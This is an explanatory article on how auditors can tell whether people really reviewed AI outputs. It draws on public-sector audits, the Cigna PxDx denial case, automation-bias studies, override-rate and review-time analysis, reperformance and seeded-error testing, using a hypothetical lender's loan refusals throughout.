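Government audit offices have begun to check individual AI systems against the rules their owners set for them. One of the most detailed examples is the Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025). In May 2024 the tax office had 43 of its own AI models in production. Its rules required an assessment of ethical risks for data projects, including AI, but by August 2024 it had not completed one for 32 of the models (74%).

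That percentage is easy to misread because the rule took effect in January 2022 and applied only to new or significantly changed work. Of the 43 models, 22 were new since that date, and 12 of those had no assessment. The tax office judged that two older models had changed significantly, and neither had an assessment, so by its own reading it had broken the rule for 14 models. The Australian National Audit Office thought this reading was too narrow because the tax office's guidance counted updates to a model or its data as significant changes.

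The auditors also examined the 14 models that the tax office had deployed between July 2023 and May 2024. They found:

- Staff had signed checklists stating that all 33 design documents for these models were "reviewed and accepted" before deployment. For 15 of the 33, the auditors found no evidence of approval.
- The business area had approved the deployment of all 14 models, but the tax office had no evidence of user acceptance testing for any of them.
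- For two of the models, the tax office had not separated the people who built the software from those who deployed it. The auditors also saw cases of staff reviewing their own changes to code.
- The tax office had no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for any of the 14.

The tax office replied that staff finalise the design documents when they deliver a model and may record updates elsewhere. Some of the missing approvals may therefore be due to poor filing. Even so, the checklists were unreliable evidence, which the auditors discovered only by comparing them with the documents they described. The tax office agreed to all seven of the auditors' recommendations. The audit covered how staff built, approved and monitored the models, so it gives little information about whether they checked individual outputs.

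A US inspection found a wider gap on a more basic requirement. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) requires a senior official to authorise each computer system before it goes into operation. According to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses had no such authorisation, and two of the other nine lacked required documents. The inspectors could not confirm that there were only 82, because the department relied on system owners to report them. For the 73 uses, no official had formally accepted the risks before staff began to use the AI. The authorisation is mainly a cybersecurity measure, so people may still have been checking the AI's outputs without it.

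The Ontario audit comes closest to the lender's problem, because it concerns people checking what an AI has written. In the procurement tests, 12 of the 20 AI scribes that the province approved recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the province did not require the software to have a sign-off feature for confirming that they had. The Auditor General recommended that vendors add one. This would create a record for each note, although a doctor could still confirm a note without reading it. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian research organisation, reported in August that the government said it had acted on some of the audit's recommendations. The Auditor General's office follows up on its recommendations after two years and again after five.

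## What shows that a particular person reviewed a particular output?

Suppose an applicant complains that the lender refused her loan without anyone looking at her application. The credit policy and software settings are evidence about refusals in general, so the lender needs event-level evidence about her own refusal to answer her.

### A filled-in review record

Regulators in other fields specified what review records must contain long before today's AI. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms, which must review certain staff messages. Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014), opening a message does not count as reviewing it, and the firm must record which message it reviewed, who reviewed it, the date, and what the firm did about any significant regulatory issue.

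The US federal regulation *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997) governs electronic records that companies keep for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A signed record must show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship.

Neither list includes the version of an AI system or the contents of the reviewer's screen. A record of an AI-recommended refusal needs both. The lender's record could look like this:

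| Field | Entry for one refusal | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Application 20871, recommendation 2, with a code computed from its text | The AI may have made several recommendations on one application |
| System version | Loan model 4.2, routing rules 17, credit policy of 3 March | A fault may affect only some versions |
| Screen contents | Saved copy showing the AI's risk score, its reason ("short employment history"), the application form and three payslips | An underwriter can't catch an error that the screen hides |
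| Reviewer and authority | R. Osei, through a personal account, with permission since 2 March to decide loans up to £25,000 | The policy requires an underwriter, and permissions change |
| Times | Opened 14 October 2026, 10:14:05; decided 10:23:40 | The review must come before the letter, and it can't have lasted longer than the interval |
| Decision | Refusal approved, stated reason changed | "Reviewed" would not reveal whether Osei agreed |
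| Reason | "Payslips show six years with one employer, so I removed the AI's reason. Repayments would take 47% of income. Our limit is 45%." | Another underwriter can check the judgment |
| What happened next | Letter locked until 10:23:40, then sent at 10:31 with the new reason; error reported to the model team | A decision that the software ignored would not protect the applicant |

An application number alone doesn't show which output a person reviewed. If the applicant corrected her income on Tuesday and the AI ran again, an approval of Monday's recommendation wouldn't show that anyone reviewed Tuesday's. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft open standard for recording work that people and AI agents share, gives each item one lasting identifier and each version its own. The version's identifier comes from a hash, a short code that is computed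 from the content and changes if the content does. An auditor can compute the hash of the recommendation on file and check whether it matches the one in the review record.

"System version" also covers more than the model. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists what auditors need to see for AI agents, including the versions of the policy, the model and the software around the model.

The reviewer's name is useful only if the software can tell people apart. The FDA rule in eCFR requires each electronic signature to belong to one person, whose identity the organisation has verified. The signature must also be linked to its record so that people can't copy it to another record by ordinary means. If the four underwriters shared a login, the lender's log could show that one of them approved the refusal but not which one. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder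 for AI agents that notes whether an action came from a shared credential or an individual one. Earlier versions of the recorder exported actions taken with a shared credential as if a named user had taken them.

An auditor also needs to know whether the named reviewer had the authority to approve the output. In April 2026 the FDA wrote to a drug maker that had used AI agents to draft product specifications and procedures without properly reviewing them. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) warns that if the company resumes production with AI's help, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent. A sales manager's signature would not be enough. An auditor therefore compares the name in each record with the list of people who held the authorised role on the date of the review.

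### Decisions that are more than yes or no

Osei approved the refusal but changed the reason. If the lender's software offered only "approve" and "reject", the record would not show that correction. Shahid and colleagues' format for an edited output stores the hash of the AI's draft, each change, the final text, the reviewer's reason, the relevant policies and the time. An optional flag shows whether the reviewer reworded the same decision or replaced it with a different one. Without this flag, the lender might count Osei's edit as an overruled recommendation and overstate how often its underwriters disagree with the AI.

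The format also distinguishes a reviewer who declines to decide from one who never responds. At the lender, an application might be left without a decision because an underwriter knows the applicant and asks for someone else to decide, or because the deadline passes without a response. Only the missed deadline would suggest that the underwriters were short of time.

A record can also show how the reviewer reached the decision. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives a demonstration record in which an AI has to identify the faulty part of a machine. The reviewer took three numbered steps, each with a reason:

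1. Rejected an argument for blaming a sensor, because it did not apply to that machine's serial number.
2. Added evidence that replacing the sensor had not cured the fault.
3. Authorised a different diagnosis, a failed linkage.

The record also holds the AI's scores before and after the review. The sensor's score fell from 0.91 to −1.02, which left the linkage ahead at 0.84. An auditor could see from these scores how the reviewer changed the result. The data are invented. An underwriter with eight minutes per file could not write that much about every refusal. The lender might ask for a full account only when an underwriter disagrees with the AI, but then it would have much less evidence about the refusals that underwriters approve.

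### What nobody can look up later

In June 2026, members of Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, debated how to prove oversight after the fact. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, imagined a clinician who overrides a high-confidence AI recommendation. Phiri asked whether the organisation could show, six months later, what the clinician saw, which confidence score the system presented, which model version produced the recommendation, what other information was available, and whether the clinician could still intervene.

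Royce Priem replied that these are different kinds of facts. What the clinician saw and whether intervention was possible exist only at the moment of the decision, so an organisation loses them if it doesn't record them then. Other facts may survive elsewhere. At the lender, an auditor could find the model version in the deployment history and the risk score in the stored output. The applicant's details are harder to recover, because the customer database may hold only her current address and income.

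Priem's rule has exceptions. If the lender keeps old versions of its data and screen design, an engineer could rebuild what the screen should have displayed in October, but the rebuilt screen would not show that a payslip had failed to load that morning. The auditor may also be able to infer whether the refusal was still reversible. If the settings history and test results show that every letter stayed locked until approval, the letter was still locked when Osei decided. The auditor can't infer this if letters go out automatically unless somebody objects, because a letter might already have gone when the underwriter opened the file.

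The reviewer's reason is also hard to recover. Mototsugu Shiraki warned in the same discussion that people can rewrite a rationale afterwards to match the outcome. An underwriter who is asked in April about an October refusal would probably reread the file and infer a reason from it. Another participant, Remy Wehrung, expected AI monitoring tools to capture the context of decisions automatically. Shiraki agreed that software can verify that a review step took place, but said it can't supply the reviewer's reasoning if nobody recorded it.

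These are opinions from a forum. Phiri and Shiraki each proposed their own recording format, and nobody gave figures for how many organisations capture what reviewers see. Even so, the lender has to choose what to record before the reviews take place.

Saved screens for 40,000 refusals a year would contain a large amount of personal financial data. Shahid and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive material in separate, access-controlled storage and putting only a link and a hash in the permanent log. The recorder can also fail. By default, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder lets work continue when it hits an internal error. If the lender used a similar recorder, a missing entry could mean either that nobody reviewed the refusal or that the recorder failed. The lender could remove that ambiguity by having the lock release a letter only after the software has saved a complete record.

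### The proof drill

The lender could test whether its records are usable by trying to rebuild one case. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposed this exercise in The Regulatory Review in March 2026 and called it a proof drill. Staff from several departments take one recent case in which AI influenced the outcome and assemble a small file of evidence within a time limit. An independent reviewer must be able to follow the file from start to finish.

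The file has four required parts. For application 20871 they would be:

- **What happened:** the application, the AI's recommendation, Osei's edit and the final letter, all with timestamps.
- **The system in force:** the model version, its instructions and main settings on 14 October, and the approval of any significant change to them.
- **The information relied on:** the payslips and other inputs that shaped the decision, with the source of each.
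- **Accountability and learning:** the person responsible for review and escalation, the checks that took place, monitoring results for the period, and the reasons and approval for any significant change made afterwards.

This goes beyond the review record, since the second and fourth parts use system-level evidence. Bouzoukas suggests a limit of 72 hours as a starting point for some workflows, but the limit depends on risk and context. The drill applies when an AI output changes a consequential step, such as the routing or priority of a case, and not merely because a company uses AI somewhere in the process.

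If the lender can't produce the file in time, Bouzoukas would treat that as a sign of a weak control that someone should be responsible for fixing and retesting, not as proof of wrongdoing. Osei may have reviewed the application carefully, but the software may have deleted the saved screen after 30 days, or the only engineer who can export the log may be on leave. It's also possible that Osei never reviewed the application, so the auditor has to find out what happened.

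A successful drill is evidence about only one case. The auditor should choose the case, since the lender would naturally pick a well-documented one. The auditor should also check when staff created each document, because 72 hours is long enough to write a convincing explanation. Bouzoukas describes the drill but reports no trials of it, so we don't know how often organisations would pass.

### When a complete log can't answer the question

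A log can be complete and unaltered but still lack the answer an auditor needs. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) proposes an "evidentiary-adequacy criterion" to test for this. It applies to yes-or-no questions about specific events, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment, but not to broader judgments, such as whether a system is fair.

In Janssen's definition, a record answers a question if some procedure can work out the correct answer from the record's contents in every case the question covers. He argues that this is possible only if the record contains two things, either explicitly or in an equivalent form:

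- **The legal category of the event.** "File sent" has to become, for example, "personal data sent outside the company".
- **The relation the answer depends on.** This might be where some data came from, or whether a person's authority was valid when they used it.

One of his examples is "Was a human able to intervene?" Suppose the lender's software sends refusals automatically unless an underwriter stops them, and the log for one application contains three entries:

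- 10:14:05, AI recommends refusal
- 10:14:06, letter enters queue
- 10:44:06, letter sent

Perhaps an underwriter with permission to stop letters was on duty and could have cancelled this one at any time during the half hour. Or perhaps the queue belonged to a mailing company that doesn't accept cancellations, and the underwriter's permission had expired the day before. The log's three entries would be identical in both cases, so no procedure can determine from them whether a human could have intervened. Protecting the log against tampering wouldn't help, because it never contained the missing facts.

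Janssen says the record must also show who had authority at the decision point and whether they had enough time to act. The lender's software would have to record which event made the refusal final, who could stop it at that time, and until when. An auditor could piece these facts together from the log, the dated history of permissions and the mailing settings, provided the records use the same application numbers and the systems' clocks agree.

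With those additions, the auditor could establish that an underwriter was able to intervene, but not that the underwriter looked at the application. Janssen presents the two features as necessary but not sufficient. A record that has both can still be incomplete, wrongly labelled or dishonest.

The argument rests on four constructed examples, and the rule may be too strict. Janssen's plan for testing it mentions questions that depend on the legal category but not on a relation, which seems to conflict with the claim that every question needs both. He also accepts that the test could be trivial if companies' existing records already contain this information.

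The planned experiment would give the same cases to three panels of specialists in fields such as audit and data protection. The first panel would see only a log of actions, the second would also see how data and events were connected, and the third would see all of this and the legal categories. Panel members could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine from this record". If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial. In July 2026 Janssen had not yet recruited the panels and had no results.

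### How auditors check reviews of software code

Auditors have more practice with human review in software development, where one programmer commonly checks another's work. The programmer proposes a change in a pull request, a page where colleagues can read the new code, comment on it and approve it before anyone merges it into the main program. In *Demonstrating end-to-end traceability with pull requests* (2023), GitHub, which hosts pull requests, recommends making them the centre of a company's evidence because many standards require companies to trace each change to its release.

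WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* reproduces the rule on manual code reviews in PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards. Someone other than the author, with knowledge of secure coding, must review each change, and management must approve it before release. Under the standard's testing procedures, also on WithPCI, assessors read the written procedures and interview staff to check that the company requires reviews, then examine evidence of actual changes to check that the reviews took place. A document such as Stanford University IT's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews policy*, which requires a reviewer other than the author, would help only with the first check.

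Probo (2025), a compliance company, describes what auditors look for in the records of changes:

- a pull request exists
- someone other than the author reviewed it
- that person formally approved it
- the merge came after the approval

According to Probo, auditors don't use these checks to judge the quality of the code. The checks therefore show that a second person approved the change, but not how carefully that person read it.

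Suppose the lender's engineers released 600 changes to the loan software last year. The auditor would draw a sample from the installation system's records, which should include any changes that skipped review. For each sampled change, the auditor would apply the four checks and look for code the author added after approval, which the reviewer may never have seen.

Informal approvals slow this down. ISACA's *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit* explains that auditors usually rely on change tickets, where engineers discuss a change and the reviewer approves it in the same conversation. If a reviewer wrote only "seems fine, let's talk tomorrow", the auditor has to ask the engineers whether that was an approval. The lender can avoid the same problem with refusals by recording the decision in its own field.

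Some teams have no pull requests because two engineers write the code together. *Four Eyes Without Pull Requests* (a4al6a) proposes that these teams write a short policy naming this practice as their control and record the second engineer's name on every change. The article says this is weaker proof than an approved pull request. A hosting platform checks the identity of whoever approves a pull request, but an engineer working alone could type in a colleague's name.

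AI now does some of the reviewing. *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*, a May 2026 post by Mirage Security, describes a policy the company worked out with its auditors. An AI reviews low-risk code changes, which can then go live, while high-risk changes still need a human reviewer other than the author. Every week a person also reviews all the changes the AI approved. An auditor would need the individual approvals, the rule that sorts changes by risk, and the records of the weekly reviews. The policy suits changes that engineers can easily undo. If the lender handled refusals this way, an applicant could receive a refusal letter up to a week before a person checked the decision.

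Checking that the reviewer is not the author is also harder when an AI writes the code. If an engineer tells an agent to make a change and then approves it, the pull request may show different names for the author and reviewer even though only one person was involved. The company has to specify in its policy whether that engineer counts as the author.

### What counts as one review when an AI agent acts

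A loan recommendation is a single output, but an AI agent may take dozens of actions to finish a task. Suppose the lender's agent orders a credit report, reads bank statements, updates the customer's file and drafts the letter. An underwriter could review this work in three ways:

| Unit of review | What the record can show | What the underwriter may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Which steps the underwriter approved in advance | Steps the agent added or changed later |
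| Action | Who approved or stopped each step | A pattern across several harmless-looking steps |
| Session | That someone examined the finished work | The chance to prevent an action that nobody can undo |

In *Article 14 at runtime*, a Futurium post named after the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that for every consequential action, a system should record whether it allowed the action, blocked it or sent it to a person, and why. He gives the example of an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each permission looks acceptable by itself, but using all three in sequence could amount to stealing the data. A test of the model before release would not reveal what the agent later did. Sirkkavaara promotes an open-source tool that keeps such records.

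Wehrung, replying to the post, thought an auditor should start earlier, by asking who gave the agent all three permissions and why. Wehrung also worried that oversight could be disproportionate, since regulators don't inspect every keystroke of every bank employee and an agent that needed clearance for each step would lose much of its value. Another concern was that the monitoring tools could themselves be too opaque for anyone to check.

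Sirkkavaara answered that a company's justification for granting permissions is only the company's claim until someone can see how the agent used them. He also used the banking comparison to support his own argument, noting that banks score every transaction automatically and send a small fraction to people. By May the two had largely agreed that auditors need both the reasons for the permissions and the record of the actions.

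Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate recording an action from reviewing it. If the lender's agent took 12 actions for each of the 40,000 refusals, that would make 480,000 a year. Software can log them all, but four underwriters with 8,000 working hours between them would have one minute for each, even if they did nothing else. Sending only the risky actions to people is more realistic, but then the auditor also has to test the rule that picks them, and that rule can be as unpredictable as the threshold in Yorke's experiment.

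Sirkkavaara's example also shows that separate records of each action aren't enough. An auditor who looked at the reading, the export and the deletion one at a time might find nothing wrong. Janssen describes a similar case with two agents, one that reads confidential documents about a deal and another that sends messages to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted, and the breach appears only if the record connects the information in the message to the documents.

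Two designs for agent software are meant to preserve such connections. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has one evidence record per decision, containing the policy clauses behind the decision, the full chain of people and agents who delegated the task, and links to the original request and to the records of other agents and tools involved. Sharma and Shah (2026) point out in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that ordinary logs may include every call an agent made and still not show which actions it took under which delegation. With only such a log, an auditor at the lender might find that an agent changed a customer's recorded income but not whether Osei's instruction covered the change. Sharma and Shah propose an architecture but do not measure how well auditors could use the resulting records.

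ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?* summarises draft EU guidance on AI in medicines manufacturing. Under the draft, companies should keep records when a model informs a person's decision. A person may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model. The guidance was still under development in mid-2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

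Sirkkavaara also asked whether the bodies that assess AI products under EU law want records for each action, records for each session, or daily totals. Nobody in the discussion could tell him. Until there is an accepted answer, the lender's policy has to specify the unit of review, because "an underwriter reviewed the agent's work" could mean one approval per application or twelve.

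## When does a recorded approval fail to show a real review?

Osei's record for application 20871 is unusually informative because it includes a correction that only someone who had read the payslips could have made. Most of the lender's records will have only a name, two timestamps and the word "approved". An underwriter could leave the same entry whether they studied the file or just clicked through it.

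### What to examine besides the signature

Financial auditors have the same problem with managers who sign monthly reports. PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns that checking for sign-offs gives "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works, and the Center for Audit Quality repeats that warning. PCAOB staff wrote the alert after finding frequent faults in how audit firms tested companies' controls. In one round of inspections, the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on those controls in 46 of 309 audits.

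The alert's example is a company with four branches. Every month, each branch's controller (its senior accountant) compares expenses such as wages and utilities with the previous year's figures and the forecast. The controller investigates any difference above a set threshold and discusses the results with the chief financial officer. The alert lists ways an auditor might test this review, most of which also apply to the lender.

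| The branch controller's review | The underwriter's review |
|---|---|
| Could the comparison reveal the errors that matter? | Could this review reveal a wrongful refusal? |
| Are last year's figures and the forecast a sound basis for comparison? | What does the underwriter compare the AI's recommendation with? |
| Is the threshold low enough to catch a serious error? | How large a gap between stated and documented income must the underwriter follow up? |
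| Are the controllers and the finance chief competent? | Are the underwriters competent? |
| Does the review happen often enough? | Does it happen before the letter goes out? |
| For selected months, obtain the controller's information, learn what steps they took, repeat the analysis and compare results | Do the same for selected refusals |
| Observe the meetings with the finance chief or read summaries, and check any corrections | Read the notes on rejected recommendations and check what happened to the applications |

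The first five rows mostly concern how the review is designed. The last two concern what reviewers did on particular occasions, and a signature alone is not enough evidence for them.

Under the alert, the auditor also has to test whether any computer-generated report used in a review is complete and accurate. An underwriter who carefully checks an AI recommendation against the wrong applicant's payslips has not protected anyone. Nor may the auditor infer from an absence of errors that a control works, because the recommendations may have been correct even if the underwriter approved them carelessly.

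PCAOB staff alerts draw attention to existing requirements and do not create binding rules. This alert explains Auditing Standard No. 5, later renumbered AS 2201, which still requires auditors to test both the design and the operation of controls. An auditor who wants to cite the alert should check whether the PCAOB still lists it as current guidance, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its status.

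### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known dispute over such approvals concerns Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, according to internal company documents.

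The system, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Former employees told ProPublica that company doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches without opening patient files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 took ten seconds.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to a company spreadsheet. Even without data on review times, an auditor could work out that a doctor who did nothing else for eight hours on each of 40 working days would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

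The same doctor's signature was on a letter that denied payment for a patient's $350 vitamin D test as medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal. An independent reviewer then read the patient's records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. We can't tell from one overturned denial how many of the others were wrong. Appeals would be a poor way to find out, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

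Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was incorrect to describe PxDx as letting doctors reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software and not as artificial intelligence or an algorithm. A longer statement from Cigna makes several further points:

- The process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and the review comes after treatment.
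- Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it.
- Medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match.
- Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, or appeal.

The statement gives no alternative figure for how long a medical director spends on a denial. The 94% figure doesn't show whether doctors reviewed the disputed claims, which are the ones Cigna did not pay. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little here, because a doctor can approve any software's result without examining it.

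Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Some of their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this requirement. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected a reading of the plan that would let an algorithm decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button". The judge also reasoned that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm. The judge did not find that the 1.2-second figure was accurate, because a court takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true when it rules on a motion to dismiss.

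The court also relied on records to decide part of the case in Cigna's favour. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that the company had no such letters for three of the six plaintiffs. Those plaintiffs offered no evidence against this, so the court found that PxDx had not processed their claims and dismissed most of their case. An auditor given the same explanation would first test whether the software produces a letter every time, because a missing letter proves little if the software sometimes fails to produce one.

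The court also dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. It let some plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair-competition law. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the allegations about review times. It again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

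The case is still open. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides agreed to give Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request, subject to the judge's approval. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

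### Reviewers who look and still accept the error

A reviewer can also spend several minutes on a case and still approve a mistake. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to defer to a machine's advice. Experimenters can measure it because they know which advice is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested score on a standard scale of how suspicious the image is. The radiologists believed the scores came from an AI, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

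| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled cases right. An auditor who saw only the cases with correct suggestions would have judged the three groups almost equally good. The study was small and no patient's care depended on the answers, so the percentages don't predict how often radiologists miss errors in a clinic.

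Training in the use of AI does not necessarily solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, which for one group contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group's average diagnostic score was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group whose advice had no deliberate errors.

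The trial tested doctors on written cases, using a model that newer ones have since surpassed. A better model would make fewer errors, but we still wouldn't know whether doctors would catch the rest. They might catch a smaller share if long stretches of good advice made them less watchful.

The design of the review screen can also affect whether reviewers catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Requiring some participants to correct each error they flagged reduced their engagement and made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

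If the lender's software requires a written reason only when an underwriter disagrees with the AI, agreement takes one click and disagreement takes several minutes, so underwriters might disagree less often. An auditor should compare the number of steps each decision takes. The lender could even out the effort by asking underwriters for one short, specific fact from the file with every decision.

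### What an approval rate can't tell you

Outside experiments, nobody has a list of which outputs are wrong, so organisations instead use figures they can easily count, most commonly how often reviewers approve or override the AI.

Many AI coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file, so they produce a great many approval decisions. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these prompts. The company was concerned about approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them. But a 93% approval rate would also be sensible if 93% of the proposed actions were harmless and useful.

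People may also oversee an agent in ways that an approval rate doesn't measure. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which an auditor who counted only approvals would have mistaken for a decline in oversight.

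Suppose the lender reports that its underwriters override 2% of the AI's recommended refusals, or 800 a year. That figure fits very different situations:

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Correct ones overridden | Wrongful refusals sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is wrong 2% of the time and underwriters catch every error | 800 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI is wrong 20% of the time and underwriters catch a tenth of the errors | 8,000 | 800 | 0 | 7,200 |
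| The AI is wrong 20% of the time and underwriters override one file in 50 at random | 8,000 | 160 | 640 | 7,840 |

The override rate is the same in every row because it depends on three unknown quantities:

override rate = (e × c) + ((1 − e) × f)

Here *e* is the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations that they override. An auditor who knows only the override rate can't work out *c*, which matters most for the applicants.

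The override rate is more useful when the auditor knows the recommendations' error rate, *e*, from another source. If independent checks showed that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, an override rate of 2% would mean that underwriters caught at most a tenth of the errors. The auditor could then reject the claim of effective review without watching the underwriters work.

Comparing reviewers can also help if the lender assigns files at random, because each underwriter then gets about the same share of wrong recommendations. If two underwriters each reviewed 10,000 recommendations, and one overrode 400 while the other overrode 20, the gap could not come from differences in the AI's recommendations. The auditor would know whose files to read, but not which underwriter was right, since the first might be overriding good recommendations.

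A target for overrides would make the override rate weaker evidence of review. If managers expected every underwriter to override 2%, an underwriter could meet the target by rejecting every fiftieth file. A change in the rate is also ambiguous, since a fall from 4% to 1% could mean that the lender improved its model or that the underwriters had grown tired of checking it.

### What review time can rule out

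Review time has a clearer use than the override rate because it limits what the reviewer can have done. If the log shows that an underwriter approved 50 refusals in one minute, each took an average of 1.2 seconds, which is too short to read three payslips and a bank statement. The auditor can conclude that the underwriter did not examine each file during that minute, but should check whether the underwriter read the files earlier.

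A long review time proves much less than a short one. The log would show the same nine minutes and 35 seconds for application 20871 if Osei had left the file open and done something else.

Averages can mislead even more, because a reasonable average can include many rushed approvals. If the underwriters average eight minutes a file, they may have spent about that long on each, or they may have approved 90% of the files in 30 seconds each and left the other 10% open for an average of 75.5 minutes, perhaps while at lunch. The auditor therefore needs the time for every file and should look for clusters of very short reviews, especially late in the day or just before a deadline.

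A real review can be short. If the lender refuses all applicants under 18, an underwriter can confirm a date of birth in a few seconds. The auditor should time competent people on each type of file to set a minimum plausible time, then examine any reviews that took less. A log of which documents the underwriter opened is better evidence than the length of the review. If the refusal depended on income and nobody opened the payslips, even ten minutes spent on the file is weak evidence of a real review.

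As with overrides, staff can learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing the case. If the lender kept the approval button inactive for the first three minutes, an underwriter could spend those minutes reading email.

### Repeating the review

The auditor needs to know how often the AI is wrong and how often reviewers catch its errors. Published research provides few ready-made answers. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications built on language models. They found that writers often call for human oversight without saying who should review, what evidence they should use or what authority they have to overrule the AI, and that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring them.

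Reperformance gives the auditor a direct measurement. At the lender, it could work like this:

1. Draw a random sample of refusals that the AI recommended, including those the underwriters overrode.
2. Give each file to an experienced underwriter from outside the team, with the information that was available at the time.
3. Hide the AI's recommendation and the first underwriter's decision, so that neither influences the second review.
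4. Compare the new decision with both.
5. Send disagreements to a third person, since the second underwriter can also be wrong.

Step 3 matters because of automation bias. A second reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation may accept the same error as the first, and the auditor would then mistake their agreement for evidence of a real review.

Suppose the auditor repeats 400 reviews and finds that the AI was wrong in 80 of them. If the original underwriters had overridden only eight of those 80, the review would clearly be failing. But if the AI had been wrong in only eight of the 400, the auditor would have just eight chances to see whether the underwriters catch errors. Even if they had caught all eight, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 68% to 100%. (A confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample, by a method that captures the true value in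 about 95% of samples.)

Reperformance is therefore a good way to measure the AI's error rate, but the auditor learns less from it about the reviewers as the AI improves. At an error rate of 0.1%, a sample of 400 would usually contain no errors.

### Planting errors among the real outputs

When real errors are too scarce to test reviewers, the auditor can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real outputs and check whether reviewers catch them.

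Airports have tested baggage screeners with artificial threats for more than two decades. Almost none of the bags that screeners X-ray contain a weapon, so supervisors can't judge screeners by the weapons they find. Under a method called threat image projection, software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, or displays an image of a fictional bag. After the screener decides, a message reveals that the threat was artificial. The software records each hit and miss, which gives the airport a detection rate and the screener regular practice.

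To adapt this to the lender, an auditor could take old applications that the lender rightly granted, change the identifying details, and attach a recommendation to refuse that gives a plausible but false reason. Errors the AI has actually made would be the best material. The auditor would mix these files into the underwriters' normal queues over the year and record whether each underwriter rejected the recommendation, and why.

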